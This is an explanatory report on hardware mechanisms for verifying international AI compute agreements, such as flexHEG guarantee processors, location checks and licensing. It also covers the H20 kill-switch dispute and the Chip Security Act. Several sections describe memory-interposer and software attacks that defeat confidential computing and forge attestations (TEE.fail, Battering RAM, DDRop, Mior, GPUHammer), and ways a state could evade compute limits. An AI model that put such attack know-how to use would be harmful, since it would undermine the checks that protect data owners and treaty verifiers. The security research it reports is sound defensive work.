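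A secure enclosure surrounds both chips. A simple one would have seals and cameras that reveal tampering to an inspector. A more advanced one would have a fine electrical mesh in its walls and erase the secret keys if anyone broke the mesh. The enclosure has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat from a single accelerator, and every opening for air or coolant gives an attacker a possible way in. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today.

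The rules must be able to change as AI changes, so the processor accepts an update only if enough of the agreed parties have signed it. For example, seven states might hold keys, and an update might need five signatures. Four states then could not impose a rule on the other three, but any three could block a change, including an urgent security fix. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring fewer signatures for minor changes than for major ones.

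### Showing that a training run stayed below a limit

Imagine that states have agreed to train no model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer could show that it had kept to the limit like this:

1. Each accelerator restarts with its memory empty, and its guarantee processor sets a counter to zero.
2. The guarantee processor counts the calculations that its accelerator performs.
3. When the accelerator sends results to another one, the processor attaches a log listing the count for every accelerator that contributed to them.
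4. The receiving processor merges this log with its own and keeps the highest count for each accelerator. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 calculations, B adds 1,000, and B sends the result back to A. A single running total would count A's work twice and reach 5,000, while separate entries give the correct 3,000.
5. At the end, the processors add up the entries and sign a statement that the model took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. The other states check the signature without seeing the weights or the exact total.

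The log for a million accelerators would take up only about 30 megabytes. But a developer could evade the limit by stopping just below it, taking the model out and feeding it back in as "training data" for a new run. To prevent this, the processors would record a hash of incoming data and accept a large amount of data only if an auditor had examined it or it had existed for a set time. With a three-month delay, a developer who chained ten runs to reach 10²⁷ calculations would spend more than two years waiting.

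The signed statement covers only one model, so the developer must also account for its other computing to show that it has not secretly trained a larger one. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 accelerators, each performing 10¹⁸ calculations an hour. Over 100 days, that amounts to 240 million accelerator-hours. If checked records explain 200 million of them, the other 40 million could have supplied at most 4 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is below the limit.

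However, three such data centres working together could exceed it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites, because developers can spread training across several. The calculation leaves out undeclared chips, so states would also need to watch the factories.

### Neutral data centres

A verifier could also repeat part of the training. The developer would save copies of the weights at intervals, and the verifier would rerun the training between two copies of its choice and compare the results. Whoever owns the machine used for the rerun could steal the model or falsify the comparison, so Ansari discusses a proposal for a neutral cluster that both sides trust.

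*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this kind of shared infrastructure "a tall order". Putting the cluster in a neutral country would not be enough, because the chips would still come from companies that one side distrusts. The cluster could at least be small, since it would repeat only samples of the work. Petrie and colleagues think that even prototype quantities of hardware that all sides can verify would help the sides test one another's models.

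*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes a less demanding method, which uses the kind of bandwidth limit that would slow a thief copying weights. Inspectors could, for example, allow fast links within a group of 128 accelerators and only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer users in text, but it could not exchange data fast enough to join a large training run efficiently. Inspectors would need regular access to the building but would not have to see any code.

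### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms for monitoring AI hardware, verifying claims about it or enforcing rules, and sorted them into four levels of readiness. Some appear at more than one level because an easy version is ready before a secure one.

| Rating | Examples | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Physical inspections, cloud providers' records, coarse power monitoring | The methods already exist, though cloud records miss private data centres and inspectors cannot watch continuously |
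| Near-term | Location checks by software, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers | They need engineering and coordination but no fundamental research |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant calculation counters, proof of how a model was trained, flexHEG | Nobody has a working version secure enough for a treaty |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties sign | No prototype exists, and nobody has settled who would hold the keys or what happens if one party does not respond |

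The methods that rival states need most tend to be the least developed, with physical inspection the main exception. The ratings are Ansari's own judgement from published work, so they could be too pessimistic about anything chipmakers or intelligence agencies have built in secret.

Ansari, citing Petrie and colleagues' paper from April 2025, writes that confidential computing on GPUs does not yet support work on several GPUs at once. Asad and Grunseid's Blackwell tests and NVIDIA's protection for whole Vera Rubin racks have made this out of date, but neither shows that protection works across thousands of servers. Newer hardware therefore removes the simplest version of the problem, but treaty-grade attestation should still be classed as research. A rival state would also still have to trust NVIDIA's closed design.

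### Cost, delay, trade secrets and control of the rules

Operators may object to paying for equipment whose main purpose is to reassure foreign governments. Petrie and Aarne guess that operators would tolerate an extra 1–2% on the cost of a data centre in ordinary circumstances, or 5% if regulations required it. On the €30 billion that Europe plans to spend on gigafactories, 1–2% would be €300–600 million. These figures are not estimates of what the finished hardware would cost. Encryption alone could take up about 3% of an H100's computing power if it covered the links between accelerators, and about 11% if it covered the high-bandwidth memory.

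Repairs could add more, because accelerators often fail and technicians cannot open a sealed enclosure without undermining its purpose. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare accelerators inside. A separate enclosure for each accelerator would limit the loss from a failure, but it would take longer to design.

Development time is a harder problem. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. In April 2026, Ansari reported that nobody had manufactured the design or tested it against physical attacks, so that date now looks unrealistic. A project costing $10–100 million might produce a version for existing machines in two to four years if that version proved easy to integrate. Ansari expects the most secure tools to take six to eight years or more, including the time for new chips to replace old ones. By then, chipmaking may have spread to more countries, which would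 make it harder to get the tools into every new chip.

Supporters reply that states can begin with inspectors, seals and cameras and add better hardware later. That is persuasive if the states will admit inspectors. Otherwise they would need the better hardware from the start, and it is unlikely to be ready in time for an agreement in the next few years.

Chipmakers would probably refuse to publish the full design of an accelerator. FlexHEG does not require this, because the guarantee processor can check the accelerator without knowing its design, by recalculating a random sample of its results. A processor with about half a per cent of a Blackwell chip's computing power could recheck the work of one of the chip's 192 main computing units. The signed totals also protect AI developers' secrets reasonably well. But some claims, such as that a model is "safe", are too vague for a processor to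 check, and an inspector might have to read detailed records in a supervised room instead.

The most serious objection concerns who controls the rules. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) explains that its four founding companies settle major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. All four are American, so a Chinese engineer can read and contribute to the design but has no vote on it. A treaty would need a different arrangement. Petrie and colleagues also acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computing could be badly abused.

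They answer that several major states would have to approve each rule, or that states could use the hardware only to verify claims, not to enforce rules. The second answer is stronger because it avoids most of the dispute over disabling other people's chips. But it also gives up enforcement, which weaker states might want. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that rules built into the chips could give these states lasting influence over how stronger ones use AI. A chip-producing state could eventually escape those rules by making ordinary chips again, but without a complete domestic supply chain, it would need years of preparation or help from others.

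## Do the protections hold against someone who has the machine?

A treaty that relied on guarantee processors would depend on secret keys inside machines that a rival state owns. Cloud privacy, location checks and the protection of model weights also rely on the chip to keep its key secret from whoever has the machine. That may be a cloud technician with a few minutes alone at a rack, a smuggler with a warehouse of servers or an intelligence agency with a laboratory.

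Since 2025, researchers have shown that the assumption fails for the host processors beside AI accelerators, and that the equipment needed to break it costs less than many laptops. They did not need an accelerator's key, because an attacker who controls the host can pass off someone else's accelerator as the one in the machine.

### How TEE.fail recovers signing keys

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a weakness in the encryption of a protected virtual machine's memory. Identical data at the same address produces the same ciphertext, or scrambled data, for as long as the encryption key stays the same. An observer cannot decrypt the ciphertext but can notice when it repeats. If a program always stored a scan's priority, "urgent" or "routine", at one address, the observer would see only two patterns there and, after learning what one meant, could read every later entry.

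The TEE.fail attack, disclosed in October 2025, uses this weakness against digital signatures. Each signature needs a secret one-time number, and anyone who learns that number can calculate the signing key. The processor uses the number's digits to look up values in a table, so the repeated ciphertexts reveal the digits. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) recovered an Intel key from a single signing operation.

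To carry out TEE.fail, an attacker needs control of the server's operating system and physical access to insert a device called an interposer between a memory module and its slot. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) quotes a press account describing TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

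The results differ between the three companies:

- On an Intel server, the researchers recovered the key with which the processor vouches for its attestations. The server was fully updated, and Intel's own checks rated it as trusted. With this key, they could sign a report that described any software they liked, on a computer with no protection at all.
- For NVIDIA, they presented a genuine attestation from an accelerator in another computer as if it were their own. They could then run AI programs without protection and still pass the check.
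- On an AMD server, they took signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. These were the program's keys and not AMD's, so the researchers did not forge an AMD attestation.

An attacker could use the first two results together to fool an AI developer that releases its decryption key only after checking the host and the accelerator. The fresh random number in the exchange does not prevent this, because the distant accelerator signs it correctly. The developer relies on the host's software to show that the accelerator is in the same machine, and the forged Intel report hides that the attacker has replaced that software.

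One compromised machine can expose a secret that many machines share. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network that is meant to keep its users' contracts private. All of its validating computers share one master key, and the researchers obtained it from a single machine. A developer that copies the same weights to thousands of servers has a similar problem.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and DDRop

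TEE.fail is a passive attack because its interposer only records traffic, whereas an active interposer changes what the memory receives. The table compares four attacks that researchers disclosed between autumn 2025 and September 2026. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Cost of parts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records traffic | Under $1,000 | Recovered an attestation key for SGX, Intel's older protection for single programs |
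| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects the processor to other addresses | Under €50 | Broke Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records traffic | Under $1,000 | Recovered Intel attestation keys, and other keys from inside an AMD protected machine |
| DDRop | DDR5 | Discards data on its way to the memory | $159 | Read and altered Intel TDX machines and forged their attestations |

Some of the same researchers worked on both WireTap and TEE.fail. WireTap already used second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, so TEE.fail mainly showed that moving to newer memory had not solved the problem.

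Battering RAM defeats the fix for an earlier attack, BadRAM, which some of the same researchers presented in 2024 and which made two addresses lead to the same place in memory. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025) puts the cost of that earlier attack at about $10. Intel's and AMD's processors now check for such duplicate addresses when the server starts. The Battering RAM interposer behaves normally during that check and starts redirecting addresses later, "with just a flip of a switch", as the researchers said in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025). KU Leuven, where much of the work took place, warns that maintenance staff could carry out the Battering RAM attack without leaving a trace.

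Intel's newer Xeon processors partly counter Battering RAM with an optional mode that attaches a cryptographic check to stored data, which makes it harder to substitute data from elsewhere. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) shows a way around part of this mode. It exploits the lack of "freshness", as the processor can confirm that memory is encrypted but not that it is current. If a program changes a scan from "routine" to "urgent" and the interposer discards the change, the processor later reads "routine" and detects no error.

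On Intel TDX, the researchers used discarded changes to reach the encrypted tables that control which memory a virtual machine may use. They could then read a victim's private memory and restore everything afterwards, so the victim saw nothing unusual. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that they showed this only in Intel's default mode. But an attacker can forge the attestation of their own virtual machine in the stricter mode too, so a customer who insists on that mode could still send data to a machine with a backdoor.

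DDRop is also more practical than its predecessors. TEE.fail had to slow the memory down so that old laboratory equipment could keep up, and an alert operator might notice the slowdown. The DDRop device runs at full speed, takes minutes to install and needs no second visit. The researchers have published the designs, which lets other laboratories test future fixes but also saves an attacker most of the engineering work.

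### Why no fix is close

Intel and AMD say that physical attacks are outside what they promise. In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) said that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against a physical attacker and no protection against altered or replayed data. It did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public list of vulnerabilities. Security teams use that list to decide what to fix, so they can easily overlook an attack that is not on it. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the later attack of that name affects Xeon processors up to the Xeon 6 family and leaves the company's position unchanged. Asad and Grunseid measured the speed of confidential computing on a server with Xeon 6 processors.

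AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

Intel and AMD stated these limits years before the attacks, so they have not broken a promise. NVIDIA's position is more awkward because its white paper lists interposers on the host's memory among the basic physical attacks it aims to resist, but that protection comes from Intel and AMD, which exclude such attacks. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports that the researchers told NVIDIA in June 2025 and that the company acknowledged the issue. NVIDIA cannot fix another company's processor, but it could stop telling customers that the combined system is meant to resist these attacks.

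A software update will not solve the problem. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption engine in existing processors that way. Intel's earlier protection for personal computers produced different ciphertext each time it encrypted the same data, but it covered at most 512 megabytes, while the server version has to cover as much as a terabyte. This stronger method slows memory down, and De Meulemeester and Wilke say that Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned it.

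One alternative they list is to integrate the memory with the processor, which would leave no slot for an interposer. NVIDIA's accelerators already have their high-bandwidth memory in the same package, which is one reason these attacks go through the host. But integrated memory is limited in size, and operators cannot add to it later. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) describes protection against attacks through the back of the silicon. The protection appears to be for AMD's Versal chips, not its server processors, and it would not stop anyone from tapping a memory slot.

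### Proving which organisation has the machine

An interposer works only for someone with physical access to the machine, so a customer can ask who has that access. Sakurai proposes that a cloud provider or a bank sign a certificate for the unique identity number of each processor it keeps in a guarded building. The customer checks this certificate along with the usual attestation. An attacker who has broken a processor at home can still sign false reports with its key, but the customer can reject them because that processor's number has no certificate. The extra check took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests on Intel TDX.

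AMD and Intel have similar schemes. AMD's gives each registered cloud provider a signing key that ties a report to that provider. Intel's should let any owner endorse its own machines, but it covers only Intel's products.

Sakurai thinks such certificates could also help with a separate weakness. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to the customer's encrypted connection. None prevented an attacker from letting a legitimate machine pass the check and then diverting the customer's data to a compromised one. The finding affects Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp users.

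However, a certificate from the owner does not show that the owner is trustworthy. Sakurai does not consider attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, and makes the organisation responsible for guarding those machines. The scheme would therefore protect the European hospital from a criminal with a server in a garage, but not from a technician at the cloud provider.

### Attacks that leave the server closed

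An operator can also attack its customers through software. Mior, an attack from ETH Zurich, needs a device such as a graphics card and control of both the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. A cloud operator has all three. According to *Mior* (2026), the attack diverts messages from AMD's security processor to the attacker's device during start-up. The security processor detects no error, but part of the table that protects customers' memory stays empty.

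The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that researchers could read and change a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They also made a malicious machine present the attestation of a harmless one. They tested one current AMD processor and think two earlier generations may be vulnerable too.

AMD treated Mior differently from TEE.fail because its threat model assumes that the BIOS may be hostile, which puts the attack in scope. AMD lists a firmware fix dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers the full platform firmware in December. The distinction is odd from a customer's point of view, because patients' scans are exposed whether an operator reads them by changing the BIOS or by physically tampering with the hardware, yet AMD repairs only the BIOS flaw.

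Three other findings from 2026 concern what a hostile host can learn without an interposer:

- Skyfall, by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, recovers data that an AMD processor leaves behind when the host makes a protected machine fail to start. The researchers obtained a disk-encryption key, although they had changed the test machine so that it paused at a convenient moment. *SKYFALL* traces the leak partly to gaps in AMD's repairs for an earlier group of flaws. AMD planned to send server makers new firmware in November.
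- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Milan is an older generation, but this is exactly the kind of secret that a root of trust exists to protect.
- TDXRay lets a host infer data from the way a protected machine uses shared parts of an Intel processor. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) replies that software inside the protected machine can prevent this by following the company's guidance, which leaves the work to customers.

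Another customer who shares the accelerator may also be able to attack it. Memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, and reading one row of cells many times in quick succession can disturb the charges in the next row. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto used this effect to flip eight bits in an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation accelerator with GDDR6 memory. They only needed to run a program on the same accelerator as the victim.

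A flipped bit does the most damage in the exponent of a weight. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 turns it into 32,768. One such flip reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. If that happened to the hospital's model, the server would still answer promptly, but its answers would be useless. Regular tests with old scans would reveal the problem.

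NVIDIA recommended turning on error correction, which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair a single flipped bit. On the A6000, this uses 6.25% of the memory and slows AI work by up to 10%. With a 10% slowdown, an operator with 1,000 accelerators would need about 111 more to restore its output. Newer data centre accelerators, including Hopper and Blackwell, have error correction on by default, and the researchers found no bit flips in an A100 with high-bandwidth memory. The risk is therefore highest for cheaper cards that several customers share.

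Three attacks from April 2026, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, flip bits in the tables that control which program may use which part of the accelerator's memory. An attacker can then reach other programs' data and, from there, attack the host. GPUBreach combines this with bugs in NVIDIA's driver to take over the host even when the usual barrier between devices and host memory is on. Error correction repairs single flips but can miss errors when several bits change together.

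Intruders do not need this much ingenuity when simpler flaws remain unpatched. AMI released a fix for the login bypass in its management controller firmware in March 2025, more than three months before CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited. Eclypsium, the security company that found the flaw, warned that an intruder could use it to install malicious firmware, damage the server or restart it endlessly. Operators remained exposed until their server maker passed on the fix and they installed it.

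Container software has caused similar trouble. A container is a package that holds a program and lets many customers' programs share one operating system. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed NVIDIAScape, a flaw in the NVIDIA software that gives containers access to accelerators. A malicious container could use the flaw to take control of the whole host, which Wiz demonstrated with three lines of instructions. Wiz estimated that 37% of cloud environments contained the vulnerable software. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8. Confidential computing should still prevent an intruder who takes over the host from reading a separate protected machine, but it does not help customers whose containers run inside the same protected machine as the malicious one.

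### Implants added during manufacture

An attacker who plants a malicious component in hardware before it reaches the buyer does not have to break in later. In *A2* (2016), Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan made a working processor with a hidden component about the size of one logic gate. A program could charge the component by repeating an unusual operation many times. Once charged, the component gave the program full control of the processor. Ordinary tests would almost never trigger it.

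Inspection can find many such changes. Puschner and colleagues (2023) compared microscope images of four chips with the chips' full layouts and found 37 of 40 deliberate alterations. But those chips had much coarser circuits than a current accelerator, and NVIDIA does not publish its layouts.

The most famous alleged case remains unproven. In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese agents had added tiny spy chips to Supermicro server boards during manufacture, and named Apple and Amazon among the companies affected. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro firmly denied it, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. An outside firm hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware on the boards it tested. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published another article in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board.

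There is better evidence of tampering by other states. An internal NSA document from 2010, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes how the agency intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign buyers, installed hidden devices and sent it on. In September 2024 thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon after Israel had arranged for them to be made with explosives inside. Neither case involved AI hardware, but they show that states will interfere with deliveries and even production when the target is important enough.

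Altering a circuit is still a difficult way to attack, because the attacker has to plan the change before production and cannot correct it afterwards. Malicious firmware on a management controller can do much of the same damage, and an attacker can install it from another country. Most operators should therefore check their firmware before they buy X-ray equipment. The exceptions are rival states that share a data centre and organisations that expect a leading intelligence agency to target them, such as developers aiming for SL5.

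### What the findings mean for each view

Cloud companies sell confidential computing as protection from themselves, but their staff have physical access to the machines and routinely replace memory modules. Intel and AMD treat attacks by anyone with that access as out of scope. Intel advises customers to understand how the machines they trust are physically protected, and says owners can demonstrate which machines they control. In effect, this asks customers to trust the operator, which they bought the product to avoid. Schneier objects that physical access is the threat these protections are supposed to stop, and *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* points to "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" among companies that use them.

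If a technician stole the hospital's scans with an interposer, Intel could cite its exclusion of such attacks, and the cloud provider could say that the server had passed every check. A contract could settle who is responsible if the provider accepted liability for physical attacks by its own staff and let auditors see who had opened which server. Guarding the building is the only defence available today, so the provider is the right party to accept these terms, even though its own staff might be the attackers.

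The software flaws strengthen the case for holding manufacturers responsible for their products, because only AMD, AMI and NVIDIA could write the repairs. The physical attacks also strengthen it, though less obviously. Only Intel and AMD can redesign the memory encryption, and excluding these attacks in a technical paper relieves them of much of the pressure to do so.

A government worried about foreign control has reason to be more cautious about confidential computing than its vendors suggest. De Meulemeester and colleagues list access compelled by law enforcement as one way to install their device. If American authorities could order an American provider to install one in Frankfurt, American encryption would be a poor substitute for using a European operator.

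AI developers have the least room for error, because a thief can steal a model's weights from any one server that holds them. Until processors resist physical attacks better, a developer is safer keeping its best model in a few buildings whose staff it has vetted, even if servers elsewhere pass attestation.

Location checks can tolerate more failures. Each accelerator has its own key, so a smuggler has to extract one for every chip. Extraction that destroys the chip is pointless for someone who wants to use it. Using another accelerator's attestation does not help either, because the answer has to come from the accelerator listed in the register, which is the smuggled one, and a message from Singapore to Shenzhen and back still takes at least 26 milliseconds. A software attack like the one on AMD's Milan processors would be far more damaging, because a smuggler could easily repeat it on thousands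 of chips.

A state that wanted to cheat on a treaty would own all the machines and could work on them for years. If each accelerator performs 10¹⁸ calculations an hour, a hidden training run of 10²⁶ calculations over 100 days would need about 42,000 accelerators, or some 5,200 servers with eight each. DDRop devices for all the servers would cost around $830,000 in parts, which a major power could easily afford. Today's commercial confidential computing therefore cannot verify a treaty by itself. Publishing the chip's design would not change this, because the attack works through the memory slots. Inspectors would have to rely on seals, cameras and enclosures to keep people away from those slots.

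## Can a chip be traceable without giving others the power to disable it?

A location check that works well enough for the exporting state may still worry a foreign buyer, because someone who can locate a chip from Washington might also be able to switch it off. China's government raised this suspicion about NVIDIA's H20 in 2025, and NVIDIA denied it. Whether the suspicion is fair depends on what the chip can do, because "tracking" can refer to several capabilities, some much more powerful than others.

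### Five capabilities, from identity to remote shutdown

| Capability | What it needs | Does it make the next one easier? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting identity | A secret key in the chip and firmware that signs with it | Yes, because a location check times the same signed reply |
| Reporting location | A software or firmware update, a network connection and landmark servers | Hardly, because timing a reply reveals nothing about the chip's work |
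| Reporting workload | Counters or logs that the owner cannot falsify | A little, because a licence could depend on the workload but need not |
| Refusing to run without a renewed licence | Firmware that checks an expiry date, a clock or counter that the owner cannot reset, and someone to issue licences | Yes, because withholding a renewal already disables the chip after a delay |
| Shutting down on a remote command | Firmware that obeys a signed stop command, and a connection to deliver it | |

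Recent NVIDIA accelerators can already report their identity, and adding location would not take much more work. James Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he did not expect the update to be much work for NVIDIA. Earlier research cited in the same article found that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good location accuracy worldwide. According to the Center for AI Safety, working prototypes already run on H100s.

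Workload reports can vary in detail and reliability. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool already collects data on power, temperature and network traffic, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*. A rack that draws nearly its full 142 kilowatts for six weeks is clearly busy, but its power use does not show whether it is training a model or sorting scans. Proving what a chip has calculated would require something like flexHEG's guarantee processor, which nobody has manufactured.

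Reports of identity, location and workload only send out information. A licence requirement or a stop command goes much further, because it changes what the chip does. Licences work better than stop commands against smugglers, who can block a stop command by unplugging the network cable, because a licence expires even if nobody can reach the chip.

Periodic licensing is also more dangerous to honest owners. Suppose 100,000 accelerators each need a new licence every 30 days, their renewal dates are spread evenly, and each one renews on its last day. If the licensing service fails for three days, about 10,000 of them will stop working, even though nobody chose to disable them. Earlier renewal would reduce the risk, but owners would still depend on the service.

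Geofencing checks a chip's location and prevents the chip from working fully outside a permitted area. AI Frontiers notes that secure geofencing may need more extensive technical changes than a location check alone.

### China's complaint about the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 chip and asked it to submit supporting documents. The Trump administration had let the company resume H20 sales to China about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, as Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains.

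The regulator gave two grounds, according to TRT World (2025): American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips contained mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. In its statement, the regulator offered no code, test results or altered chip to support the second claim.

The first claim was true. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act*, introduced in May 2025, would have required location verification on exported chips within 180 days. It would also have ordered a study of ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could include switching them off. A Chinese official could reasonably have found this alarming. But the bill showed what some senators wanted to study for future chips and was not evidence of what the H20 could do. The H20 belongs to the Hopper generation, so it could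 probably identify itself and, after an update, answer a ping. Nobody has publicly shown that anyone could shut it down remotely.

NVIDIA denied the allegation the same day. In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. According to press reports later that month, NVIDIA asked suppliers to stop work on the chip. The company sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and its finance chief blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China for the missing orders. By November, Beijing had also imposed its ban on foreign chips in new state-funded data centres.

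It is hard to tell how much the alleged backdoor contributed to this. The guidance also helped Huawei, and a government that wanted to promote its own chips would have had reason to issue it even if it trusted NVIDIA. Still, buyers do not need proof of a backdoor to stop buying, so the exporting state can lose a market through suspicion alone.

### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published on 5 August 2025, argues against kill switches, meaning built-in ways to disable a chip. It compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. NVIDIA's GPUs are used in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, and the paper argues that a kill switch would be a single point of failure, because an attacker who learned to use it could stop all of these at once. It also argues that kill switches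 would destroy trust in American technology, and that governments have always wanted chipmakers to remove vulnerabilities, not create them.

This is a strong argument against remote shutdown. It also applies to compulsory licences, but hardly to location checks. The Center for AI Safety replies that software for answering pings could not slow or stop a chip, which would keep working normally even after someone moved it to another country. It also quotes NVIDIA's concession that software features under the user's control "are not hardware backdoors".

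Supporters also rely on the bill's wording. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version of the Chip Security Act proposed in June for the annual defence bill, nothing may "be construed to direct" the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Center for AI Safety describes similar language as a ban. This overstates its effect, because a law can leave an official free to do something without directing them to do it, and the same clause preserves the Commerce Department's other enforcement powers. A real ban would state that the Secretary may not require a kill switch under any law.

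The center's assurance about privacy has a similar problem. The center expects companies to keep the location data and to notify the government only when they have credible evidence that someone has diverted or tampered with a chip. But the June text lets the Secretary keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply that information. A European cloud provider should assume that the American government could know where its accelerators are.

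Critics feared that a modest first requirement would lead to harsher ones. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that the studies in the original bill could lead to mechanisms that degrade a chip's performance or disable it. This was a fair reading in 2025, because the bill would have required the Secretary to impose whatever extra mechanisms the study found appropriate.

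Later drafts weakened the case. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), which contains the clause on kill switches, is dated 15 July, two weeks before China's summons. By June 2026, the study no longer mentioned checking workloads or modifying illicitly acquired chips, and the Secretary could choose whether to impose its results. But the study still covers any other method the Secretary thinks appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use", which could include a licence.

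### The power to sign firmware

The argument over the bill's wording can distract from NVIDIA's existing power to sign firmware for its chips. Wccftech quotes the company's statement that its GPUs have no feature that lets NVIDIA "or a remote actor" disable them. Even if that is true, NVIDIA could sign firmware that stops working after 30 days without a renewal, which Petrie and Aarne thought might be possible even on existing chips. It would not need a location check or a new law to do so.

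The update would take effect only if the owner installed it, which protects the owner. But an owner who refused updates would also miss security fixes. If NVIDIA withdrew its reference values for the old firmware version, the chips would fail attestation, and a cloud provider might lose customers. An owner who cannot read the firmware might also install the update without knowing what it contained.

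NVIDIA and the Chinese regulator could therefore both be partly right. The H20 may have no kill switch, but NVIDIA may still be able to add one later through a signed firmware update. NVIDIA's warning about single points of failure also applies to its own signing keys. The company could fairly answer that signed firmware keeps out many more attackers than it lets in, which is enough for most buyers. A government in a dispute with Washington, however, has to worry that NVIDIA might sign such an update because American authorities had lawfully ordered it to. Nobody has publicly reported such an order to a chipmaker, but the order that led Anthropic to switch off two models makes one easier to imagine.

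The history of Fleet Intelligence also shows that the user's consent may offer little protection. NVIDIA introduced it as an optional service with an agent (a small reporting program) that customers install themselves. According to Converge Digest, the agent can only read data and cannot change the server's settings. Less than a year later, NVIDIA announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use the tool. The company could make tracking compulsory by changing its terms, without making the software more intrusive, and it could do the same with a licence.

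### The Clipper chip

Both sides of this debate cite the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the Clinton administration announced in 1993. The NSA designed it with a secret cipher. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of that key. Police with legal authority to tap a call could obtain both halves and decrypt the conversation.

A Clipper phone sent an extra block of data with each call so that the police could decrypt the call. The block contained the chip's serial number, an encrypted copy of the key for that call, and a 16-bit checksum (a short number for detecting errors). The receiving chip would not decrypt the call unless the checksum was right. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, pointed out that 16 bits allow only 65,536 values. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes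 on average on the device he tested. The call then had the full protection of the government's cipher, but the key in the block was useless to the police.

NVIDIA cites flaws in the Clipper chip that could have let malicious parties tamper with the system. Blaze's attack on Clipper let the phone's own user escape surveillance, but it did not help an outsider listen in. The attack is more relevant to smuggling than to hacking because it shows that whoever holds the device can work on defeating the check. A location check relies on a full digital signature, so it is much harder to defeat by guessing than Clipper's check was.

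Clipper failed mainly because people did not want it. Civil liberties groups and technology companies objected, few customers bought the phones, and foreigners had no reason to choose encryption that the American government could read when they could get other encryption elsewhere. The government had given up on the chip by 1996.

The Center for AI Safety gives three reasons why location checks are different: they do not read anyone's data, they need no new hardware, and the process would be open and run by companies. The first reason is the strongest, because a ping reveals nothing about what the chip is calculating. The second is less reassuring, because whoever can add a mechanism through an update can also extend it through another. And companies would not run the process entirely on their own if the Commerce Secretary kept a record of chips and their users.

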